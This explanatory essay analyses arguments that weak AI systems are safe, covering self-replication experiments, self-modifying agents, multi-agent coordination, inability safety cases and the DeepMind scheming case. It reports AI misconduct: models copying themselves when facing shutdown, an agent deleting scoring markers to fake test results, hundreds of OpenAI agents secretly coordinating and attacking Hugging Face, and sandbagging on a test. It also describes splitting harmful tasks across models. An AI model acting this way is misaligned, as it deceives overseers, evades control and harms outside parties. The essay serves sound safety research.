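AISI designed RepliBench to measure replication ability and track changes in it, but the results can also support inability arguments. If a model cannot do every component task, it probably cannot replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to. Still, rising scores weaken any inability argument based on RepliBench, whether or not any model can replicate on the open internet.

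In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication instead of its parts. They asked 32 AI systems to create a separate, running copy of themselves on a device they had access to. Each system combined a language model with the same agent program, and each had ten tries. Eleven succeeded at least once. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

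Pan and colleagues also found an apparent threshold, as they saw replication only in models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. But ten tries per system are too few to locate a threshold precisely. A system with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may also have had the ability.

### Criticism of the Fudan tests

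The Fudan group had claimed in an earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), that two models could copy themselves, which many governments and scientists wanted AI never to do. Critics replied that the systems had mostly copied files, started programs and fixed errors, which language models already did well, and that computer viruses had copied themselves for decades. But a virus usually relies on a fixed method and stops spreading once people patch the flaw it uses. A language model might find another way in, but the Fudan tests did not measure whether it could.

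The systems also had a large advantage because they started with access to the target. According to Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, they had to pass a login check, but the researchers had built the login service themselves on a local network, for ethical reasons. None of the systems had to earn money or hide from anyone.

Sources also disagree about whether any system has replicated unprompted. Pan and colleagues built a scenario in which a system working on something else came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself. Müller and colleagues cite this as replication without explicit prompting, but AISI said in December 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The two statements are compatible if "spontaneously" excludes a scenario that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour.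 The dispute matters little for the threshold claim, which covers misuse, because a person can tell the system to replicate.

The research group Palisade reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) that an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters broke into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of itself there in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse.

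As these results accumulated, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped using replication as a threshold in their rules. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but Air and colleagues note that the 2026 version removes it from the list. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Surviving outside the laboratory

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the quality of the evidence on eight abilities and tendencies that might help an AI system escape control. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", its lowest grade, because Pan's study and RepliBench had conflicting results. The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only studies published up to August 2025, so it leaves out Palisade's. The two results conflict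 less than the rating suggests, because the systems in Pan's study could copy themselves to a machine that was already open to them, while the models tested in RepliBench failed at some of the work needed to reach such a machine and keep it.

Copies multiply, like the cane toads, only if each one leaves more than one successor on average. If a copy makes a attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the population grows when

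a × p > 1

A copy needs just over three attempts if p is 33%, and more than 100 if p is 1%. Laboratory studies estimate p for targets, usually easy ones, that researchers chose or built. They provide very little evidence about a, which depends on how quickly the owners of infected machines notice.

Those owners could notice many signs, such as the transfer of a huge file and a graphics processor running at full load. Air and colleagues add that few computers on the internet have suitable processors, and that finding ones a model can also break into is probably the main obstacle. A copy could rent a machine instead. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, estimates that renting one high-end processor costs $100 to $200 for two days, so each copy would have to earn or steal $50 to $100 a day to keep running.

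An agent could avoid moving a large file by copying only its instructions and small agent program while continuing to use a model on a company's servers. Such copies would spread easily, but the company could cut them all off at once. Pan and colleagues chose open models mainly because a copy that depends on someone else's server has not really separated from the original.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that a system would need to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world to escape human control, and that systems of the time could not do this. Their judgement may still hold for replication, but researchers cannot responsibly check it fully, because the only conclusive test would be to release a replicating system on the internet and see whether people could get rid of it. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that a lack of realistic evidence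 does not show that a system lacks the ability.

### Whether the copies would evolve

The evolving AI that Müller and colleagues fear would need inherited differences as well as copying. A system that copies its weight file exactly passes on no differences in its weights. In November 2026, Hintze published experiments on copying methods that do pass on such differences.

He worked with tiny language models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each model learned to output one piece of text, its "genome", which was both the program for building and training a new model and the text that the new model learned. If a model made a mistake in the text, its offspring inherited it. In the first lineage, every mistake was fatal. In later versions, selection improved how well the models copied themselves, and one lineage evolved to play a simple block-catching game perfectly.

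These models are thousands of times smaller than those in the Fudan tests and would fall below every proposed limit on general ability. They could evolve because Hintze's software ran each genome, trained each offspring and prompted it to reproduce, much as a host cell copies a virus. A much larger AI model wrote the first genome. When Hintze asked other models to write one, the smallest that succeeded had 27 billion parameters.

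Large models face a different obstacle, which is the computing time needed to train good copies. Hintze had a model with 0.6 billion parameters teach a new model of the same size from its own output. After two days of training on a high-end processor, the new model had learned to copy the genome well, but on standard tests it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Making 100 better-taught offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze concludes that evolving a population of good copies this way is infeasible for now, though cheaper hardware could change that.

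His results also suggest that evolution can limit itself. Since most mutations do harm, selection favours accurate copying, and some of his populations reduced their mutation rate to zero and stopped evolving. But an AI system that can both copy and modify itself could evolve even if its weights never changed, because a copy could inherit notes or instructions that its parent had rewritten.

### Four things a system can change

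Anyone writing a rule against self-modification has to specify which changes it covers, because a system can change several things about itself and each requires a different kind of access.

| What changes | What the system needs | How people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Access to the weight file and hardware for training | Restore an earlier file |
| Code around the model | Permission to edit its own program | Restore an earlier version |
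| Instructions | Permission to edit the text that guides it | Restore the original text |
| Memory | A place to keep notes between jobs | Delete the notes, including the useful ones |

Changing its own weights is the most powerful way for a model to modify itself, and the easiest to prevent, since most models have no access to their weight files. Researchers have nevertheless built language models that write their own training examples and update their weights on them, as Hintze mentions. Memory is the least powerful way. A coding assistant that records which commands failed yesterday and avoids them today has changed what it can do. If this counts as self-modification, many ordinary products already fail the condition.

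Notes, like code, can give an agent new abilities. If an agent writes itself a detailed procedure for a task it used to fail, and follows it from then on, the effect may be the same as adding a new function to its program. A defender of the view could reasonably exempt memory and ban only changes to weights and code, but that ban would still allow the agent to gain abilities this way.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

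The best-known experiment on self-modifying code is *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues. It is named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Schmidhuber's machine would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead and kept an archive of successful variants to modify further.

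The process starts with an archive that contains one agent, a language model with a simple program that lets it read and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and agents that have had few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks the parent failed and suggests a change to the parent's code.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the change, which produces a new agent.
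4. The new agent takes a programming test.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the software discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of a set of real software bugs, up from 20% for the original. On a separate set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from about 14% to 31%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Some of the best agents descended from mediocre ones that would have been discarded if the process had kept only the current leader.

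The language model inside the agents stayed the same throughout, so a regulator who checked only its weights would have found no change, even though the system's score had more than doubled. The starting agent failed four out of five tasks, so a system can improve its own program without being very good at programming. It must still be able to write changes that work, which makes self-improvement less likely in the weakest models.

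Boudry points out that the designers chose the programming tests and so decided which agents would have offspring. The agents also could not change how the software chose parents or maintained the archive. He sees this as breeding, far removed from natural selection.

Human control of the test did not guarantee the intended result. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have run software tests that they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims, despite instructions to leave them alone. Ofria's digital organisms, which were far simpler, got past his test in a similar way.

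Some other systems leave people less control over the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a job. An agent of this kind that passes an inspection before release may be a different program by the end of its first day in use.

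### When AI leads the research

A developer could stop a system from changing any part of itself and still use it to build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, because someone also has to decide what to try and judge whether it worked. Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

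Anthropic cautions that it used its own models to make these ratings. If the models rate work by AI too generously, the 26% figure is too high. A constant bias would not easily explain such a large rise, but a change in the model doing the rating might explain part of it. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, and nobody outside it has access to the underlying work.

Even if the true figure is only half as high, it weakens the case for banning self-modification, because none of this work requires Claude to alter itself. People decide to train each new model, and it doesn't change after release. The ban is meant to prevent a takeover by a system that drives its own improvement, but a series of unchanging models could produce much of the same growth in capability, as long as people keep approving the next one. Their approval is a real safeguard, but it depends on their understanding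 what they approve, which becomes harder as they do less of the work.

### Agents that were supposed to be alone

The clearest evidence on coordination comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, each meant to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

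METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. In this they resembled the racing program that drove in circles to collect points, except that hundreds of agents pursued the score together and damaged a company unconnected to the test. Around 500 agents did not join the attack, but it still happened.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening either. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

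The incident bears on the claim that a human-level system is safe if it cannot coordinate. It does not refute a claim about weak systems, because these agents were far from weak. OpenAI had put the agents in separate environments and expected the separation to hold, but it had not removed their ability to cooperate. A system that can write and read messages can coordinate as soon as it finds a shared place to leave them. The digital organisms and pricing programs in earlier experiments could not have built a message board, but the pricing programs kept prices high together without exchanging messages.

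### How safe parts make an unsafe whole

People can also combine systems deliberately. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that testing each model separately can miss this danger. In their experiments, a user split up a harmful task. A strong model with good safeguards did the difficult parts that looked innocent, and a weak model without safeguards did the easy parts that were plainly malicious. In one experiment on producing insecure code, two models together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither alone succeeded more than 3%.

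The chain argument explains why. Suppose a task has three steps, and let pᵢ(m) be the chance that model m completes step i, counting a refusal as a failure. If the user gives each step to the better model, the chance of finishing is

P = max p₁(m) × max p₂(m) × max p₃(m)

where each maximum is over the available models. With invented numbers, the effect looks like this.

| | Step 1 (hard) | Step 2 (hard) | Step 3 (malicious) | Whole task |
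|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 95% | 95% | 0%, because it refuses | 0% |
| Weak model | 10% | 30% | 90% | about 3% |
| Both together | 95% | 95% | 90% | about 81% |

A developer who tested either model alone would find it almost useless for the task. The strong model could be working as intended, since none of its outputs look harmful.

Two AI systems that are each below the capability threshold may exceed it when they work together. Defenders of the claim that systems below the threshold are safe can answer that the combination is itself a system, so the claim covers it only if its own capability is below the threshold. This answer keeps the claim intact but makes it much harder to apply, because a developer cannot test a model in combination with every other model that a stranger might download.

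Combining systems doesn't help, however, if no available system can do a necessary step, because the maximum for that step is zero and so is the product. The experiments by Jones and his co-authors also needed one strong model. Combining two weak models with the same weaknesses would have helped little.

Harm can also arise when nobody intends it. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), divide failures among groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In one of their examples, two driving agents have learned different countries' customs for letting an ambulance pass. Each behaves correctly among drivers from its own country, so testing it there would reveal no fault, but when the two meet, they often block the road.

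They also warn that a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of more limited agents with different skills and tools, which it calls "patchwork AGI". For example, an agent asked for a financial report might pay one agent to search for company accounts, another to extract the figures and a third to run the calculations. None of them could write the report alone. As people add more specialists, the network can take on more kinds of work, and it might reach general ability without any developer having built or tested a general system.

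Companies already combine people with limited skills to do what no single employee could, such as build an airliner. But they also spend a great deal on managers and inspectors, because work often goes wrong when it passes from one person to another. If each handover between agents preserves the work 95% of the time, a job with 20 handovers comes out right only 36% of the time. A network of weak agents may therefore be much less capable than a list of its members' skills suggests. Tomašev and colleagues argue that patchwork AGI, a general intelligence made up of many limited agents, is possible, but nobody has yet shown that a network of clearly limited agents can do most of what a person can do. Their argument is a good reason to test networks, but a weaker reason to expect that weak agents will soon form a general intelligence.

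### Permissions instead of weakness

Defenders of limited systems have a good reply to much of this evidence. In every case, the system needed something from its surroundings that people could have withheld. A model cannot copy a weight file it cannot read, or change a program it has no permission to edit. Agents on unconnected networks cannot share a message board. On this view, people should rely on permissions and infrastructure to keep the three abilities out of a system, whether or not it would be clever enough to use them.

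Hintze's experiments show that restricting a model's environment can keep it from gaining an ability. His tiny models had no network access and could not start other programs, read one another's files or write outside their own directories. These restrictions made it impossible for a model to simply copy its parent's file, which thousands of generations of selection could otherwise have favoured.

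Outside the system, cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents large amounts of computing power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed forbidding any attempt at self-replication, partly because simple attempts are fairly easy to detect. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade with one another only inside controlled markets, where operators can keep records, track each agent's reputation and limit contact with the outside world. All these measures apply to affordances, as do most of Rana and Singh's conditions.

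A system's capability still matters when permissions limit what it can do, however. OpenAI also had barriers between its agents, and the agents got past them. Barriers that hold a tiny model may have a gap that a strong one will find, so stronger systems need stronger barriers. Permissions are easier to enforce on a weak system, but its weakness cannot replace them.

The reply also holds only if whoever runs the system wants the restrictions. A company that hosts a model can lock its weight file, but once it publishes the weights, anyone who runs the model decides what it may read, edit and contact. The smallest models that replicated in the Fudan tests run on a personal computer, and the computer's owner can give them any permission.

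## Showing by tests that a system is too weak to do harm

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the only argument left for its safety is that the model is too weak to do serious harm, whatever people connect it to. Developers who keep their weights private often make the same argument, because it is simpler than showing that safeguards work or that a system has good intentions.

### The inability argument

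Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four ways to argue that an AI system is safe, with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is a baby who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even unguarded. In a control argument, he could steal it but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he is free and able to steal it but firmly law-abiding. In a deference argument, the owner relies on the judgment of a security firm, which stands for a trusted AI adviser.

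An inability argument has to hold even if people remove every restriction on the system and run it on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Testers should not ask a model to build a real weapon to see whether it can, so they use safe stand-in tasks. To find out whether a system could earn money and copy itself across the internet, for example, they might ask it to open an account on a website that pays for small jobs.

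The argument then depends on five claims:

1. A system that fails the stand-in tasks could not carry out the dangerous plans they represent.
2. The system fails the tasks even after the testers train it to do them.
3. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
4. The system will go on failing for as long as people use it.
5. The testers are roughly as good as the users, and the system itself, at thinking of ways to cause harm.

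If each of the five claims independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 77%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.8% sure of each claim. Clymer and colleagues think the fifth could be especially hard to justify, because testers will always miss some strategies.

### From a harm to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could fill in this argument for cyberattacks. AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, developed the template together.

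The template by Goemans and colleagues starts with a claim about harm, that releasing the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't define "unacceptable" with a number because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably, so a case built on the template gives no value for the ε in the threshold claim.

Goemans and colleagues then separate familiar kinds of attack, which testers can list, from new ones, which they cannot test for because nobody has thought of them. To cover new attacks, the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the case if any appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might occur before the developer responds, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, the developer cannot keep the promise. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026),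 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about new attacks, without an argument connecting the two.

For familiar attacks, the developer looks for the easiest ways to cause harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technically minded person with no security training who finds and exploits flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. The reasoning is that a system that cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning works better for people than for AI systems with uneven abilities. For example, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's 32-step network but got stuck in the 7-step exercise.

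The developer next needs stand-in tasks, in this case exercises in finding and exploiting planted flaws, and needs to know how well people do on them without AI. Suppose there are 50 exercises. Beginners with only a search engine solve 5 on average, and people with some security training solve 20. The developer decides the system passes if beginners who use it solve fewer than 15. In the test, beginners using the system solve 8, so it passes.

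Testing people with a chatbot is not enough, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent from the model, and the agent might do better than the attacker would with a chatbot. The template therefore also calls for tests in which the model works alone or with occasional hints.

Finally, the developer has to show that the tests brought out everything the system could do. Researchers call this *elicitation*. To account for the most serious attackers, testers have to try many prompts, add tools and software, and train the model on examples until further work brings little improvement. Independent reviewers should also read the records of individual runs. Even so, a government with a private collection of software flaws could train the model on better examples than the testers had.

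Buhl and colleagues also based their sketch of a safety case on a list of capabilities that the system must not have. They do not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-future systems.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* calls its template a good, indicative argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It warns that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold and the system's honesty then matter more. In the example, a system that raised the beginners' score from 5 to 6 would probably still be safe if the tests were somewhat wrong. A system that raised it to 14 would also pass, but a small error would be enough to make that verdict wrong.

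### What zero successes can show

Suppose a system attempts a dangerous task 300 times and never succeeds. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of seeing 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099

The test is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%, which would allow up to about 10,000 successes in a million attempts. For large numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

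| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes it would allow in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may well be zero. If only one use in 10,000 is an attempt at harm, a million uses include about 100 attempts, and a 1% success rate would produce about one success. But someone who has downloaded the model can make a million attempts alone, as long as failures have only minor consequences and success is easy to recognise.

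The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the attempts people will make in real life. Testers who send the same prompt 300 times learn very little about how the system would respond to a cleverer one. Attackers share methods that work rather than picking them at random. Running more trials reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't help if the testers tried the wrong methods.

### A trial with 153 novices

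A written test of biology cannot show whether a model helps anyone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use.

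Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

This is good news, but it does not show that the models were unable to help. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 out of 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the trial is compatible with anywhere from about 16 to about 172 succeeding with language models. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6% rate, more than three times as many as took part.

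Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in the study. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the effect was positive at 86%. The language models' best result was in growing cells, where 69% of participants succeeded with them and 55% without, and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers did this combined analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

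Success rates were low because the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and because the novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Yet leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests. Written stand-in tasks can therefore exaggerate the danger, so failing them is stronger evidence that a model is too weak to do harm than passing them is evidence that it is dangerous.

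The trial partly supports the threshold claim. If the strongest models of mid-2025 gave beginners at most modest help with this work, weaker models probably gave them no more. But the trial does not cover trained biologists, who might need help with only one step, or later models, which may make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back. Five people also managed the core tasks without a language model, so a novice might succeed even if a model gives no help.

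### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about harm that comes from a system's own goals rather than from a person misusing it. They argued that even if the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro had bad goals, it would lack the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They did not try to show that the model's goals were good.

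The case rests on two claims. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a scheming system inside the company would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these. Together, the claims imply that the model cannot cause severe harm.

Phuong and colleagues tested stealth with five tasks, including covering up the traces of an action and getting forbidden content past a monitoring program. Eleven more tasks tested awareness. They found no concerning level of either ability in any model they tested. But in a task where models tried to influence people's decisions without being noticed, the models succeeded between 35% and 56% of the time.

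Six outside reviewers with backgrounds in safety engineering and AI published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument, but found that the tests only weakly supported the claim that, in real use, the model lacked the abilities needed to scheme.

One problem was that many of the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tasks because it gave up too soon or used the tools badly. Only two of the five stealth tasks meaningfully supported the case, and two others were weak evidence against it.

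A second objection is that the two findings may not be independent. The model needs both abilities to do harm, so the case survives if the researchers are wrong about only one. If each finding had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But both come from the same kind of stand-in test on the same model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a follow-up by Barrett, Bloomfield and other colleagues, also raises this weakness. If the model was hiding its abilities, or the tests were a poor guide to real use, both findings could be wrong for the same reason, and the chance of both being wrong could be as high as 10%.

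The case also compares the model with a human schemer. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI would need similar skill to do it. They acknowledged that an AI might work too fast for its overseers or write code too advanced for them to follow. If reviewers can check 100 changes to a company's software each day and an AI submits 10,000, no one would check 99% of its work, and it could slip in a harmful change without special stealth.

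People sometimes do great harm without any stealth. The reviewers cite Knight Capital's trading error and the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. An AI with access to the same controls could cause the same harm by mistake. DeepMind's case concerned only scheming, but its main claim was worded to cover any severe harm.

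A further difficulty is that the software around a language model, such as its memory and tools, could supply some of the stealth that the model lacks. The reviewers described a typical AI system inside a company as having eleven components, including memory, access to tools, monitoring and the people in charge. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of these, the language model itself. A model that starts afresh each day may never identify who checks its work. If it can keep notes, it could collect one detail a day and have the whole schedule of checks within a month. It could also break a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent.

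Google's later results show how quickly such a case can become outdated. In November 2025, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded almost every time at three of the awareness tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently. It performed much like Gemini 2.5 Pro at stealth. The same case for Gemini 3 Pro would have to rely more on the stealth tasks, and the reviewers thought only two of those were informative.

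The reviewers doubt that more tests of this kind would be enough. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion. By the formula for zero successes, that would take about three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial a second. The trials would also have to resemble real use.

### Why a test can understate what a system can do

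A system may score low on a test because the testers did not ask in the right way. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that a language model solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step", the same model solved 78.7%. A tester who had not thought of adding that sentence would have greatly underestimated the model. Testers still do not know what other effective prompts people will discover.

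Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, reported a clear example of *sandbagging* in 2024. It gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test along with a document stating that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scored above 50%. The model scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. Because the researchers deliberately gave the model a reason to score low, the result does not show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

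The main defence against a model hiding an ability is to train it on the task. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to restore the ability without the password. This is encouraging, although the ability might be harder to restore in a model that hides it without having been trained to. Clymer and colleagues point out that training can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as too few examples, or examples that show a different method from the one that suits the model.

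A system that sandbags only when it matters has to recognise when it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 by giving models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in DeepMind's safety case, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the researchers' human comparison. Gemini's ability to recognise tests removes one reason for thinking that it could not have been hiding anything, though recognising a test does not by itself lower a score. For more capable planners, this ability leads to the dilemma that Cohen and his co-authors described.

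Even an accurate score can go out of date. In 2024, researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on a set of real software bugs, and it fixed 1.3% with a simple search tool. The same model fixed 12.5% after they gave it a better way to view files, edit them and run commands. In a 2023 survey of such improvements, Tom Davidson and colleagues found that most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. So people other than the developer can afford to make many of these improvements, and if the weights are published, they don't need the developer's permission.

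The developer is usually also working to improve the same abilities. The reviewers of DeepMind's case note that awareness of its situation makes an AI agent more useful, as do the planning and creativity that stealth requires. In the example of the 50 exercises, just doubling the beginners' score, from 8 to 16, would put the system over the limit.

### Where developers have stopped claiming inability

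Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied largely on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. Since then, the leading companies have given up some of these claims for their strongest models.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not established that it was. In February 2026, OpenAI did something similar for computer attacks, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk as a precaution in its system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. By September, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level.

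The developer should have to show that the system is too weak to do harm. If the developer cannot, it should treat the system as dangerous and look for another argument for its safety. Doubt then counts against releasing the system without safeguards, even when no test has shown that it can do harm.

Companies still claim that their models are too weak to contribute to greater harms, sometimes while accepting that the same model could contribute to lesser ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

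Other safety arguments also depend partly on claims that a system is too weak to do harm. AISI expects developers of more capable systems to argue that safeguards prevent misuse. To make that argument, they still have to show that the system could not deliberately cause harm, for example by helping a user get around the safeguards.

Although none of these retreats concerns weak systems, they show that the people with the best access to these models, and a commercial interest in calling them safe, could not always demonstrate that the models were too weak to do harm.

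### How much a wide margin helps

Defenders of inability arguments can accept that every test has errors and still rely on tests if the system is far enough below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety. To measure it, testers need easier versions or parts of the dangerous task, because a score of zero on the full task doesn't show how far below the threshold a system is. One OpenAI model failed every attempt at AISI's hardest exercise, and the next one succeeded every time. A system that also fails much easier exercises is probably far below the threshold.

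Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train. The largest kind of improvement in Davidson's survey is worth a twentyfold increase in computation. One such improvement to GPT-2 would leave a gap of about 500 times, and a second would reduce it to 25 times if the gains multiplied, which they often will not. Even with generous allowances for weak elicitation and later improvements, GPT-2 would be much weaker than GPT-4, which most people consider safe enough to use.

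This is a strong reply for systems like GPT-2, and it does not depend on test scores alone. If a developer suspected that a model was hiding its ability, its scores would not reveal the margin, because such a model could score arbitrarily low. But the developer also knows the model's size, its training data and how well similar models do. Goemans and colleagues suggest following the trend from smaller to larger models, since a model of ordinary size is unlikely to have suddenly gained an ability that training on the task would not reveal.

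This kind of evidence also partly answers a broader criticism from safety engineers. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers call a system safe because they found nothing wrong with it just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A developer who left dangerous material out of the training data and kept the model small has made such decisions.

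The margin must be in the ability that could cause the harm. The drug-discovery model proposed thousands of toxic molecules, though it would have been far worse than GPT-2 at writing a paragraph. A margin in ability gives no protection against accidents like the CrowdStrike failure, because the harm depended on access.

A system far too weak to do harm is also limited in how useful it can be. Clymer and colleagues rate arguments that a system is unable to do harm as strong for weak systems, but expect them to stop working as AI improves. They think a system that could do half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, such as making enough money online to pay for copies of itself.

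## Proving mathematically that a simple system is safe

A system can pass any number of tests and still meet a situation that nobody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every situation, which would be a much better reason to trust a weak system than a wide margin on a test. Engineers already use such proofs for some safety-critical software, a practice called *formal verification*. The proofs work best on simple programs, so systems below the threshold look like good candidates.

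### A robot that stays off the stairs

Suppose a cleaning robot moves around a floor of 5 × 5 squares that also holds one crate and one door. One square is the top of a staircase, and the robot must never enter it. The robot can be on any of 25 squares, the crate on any of the other 24, and the door open or closed, so this world has 25 × 24 × 2 = 1,200 states. A computer can check them as follows:

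1. Make a list that contains only the starting state.
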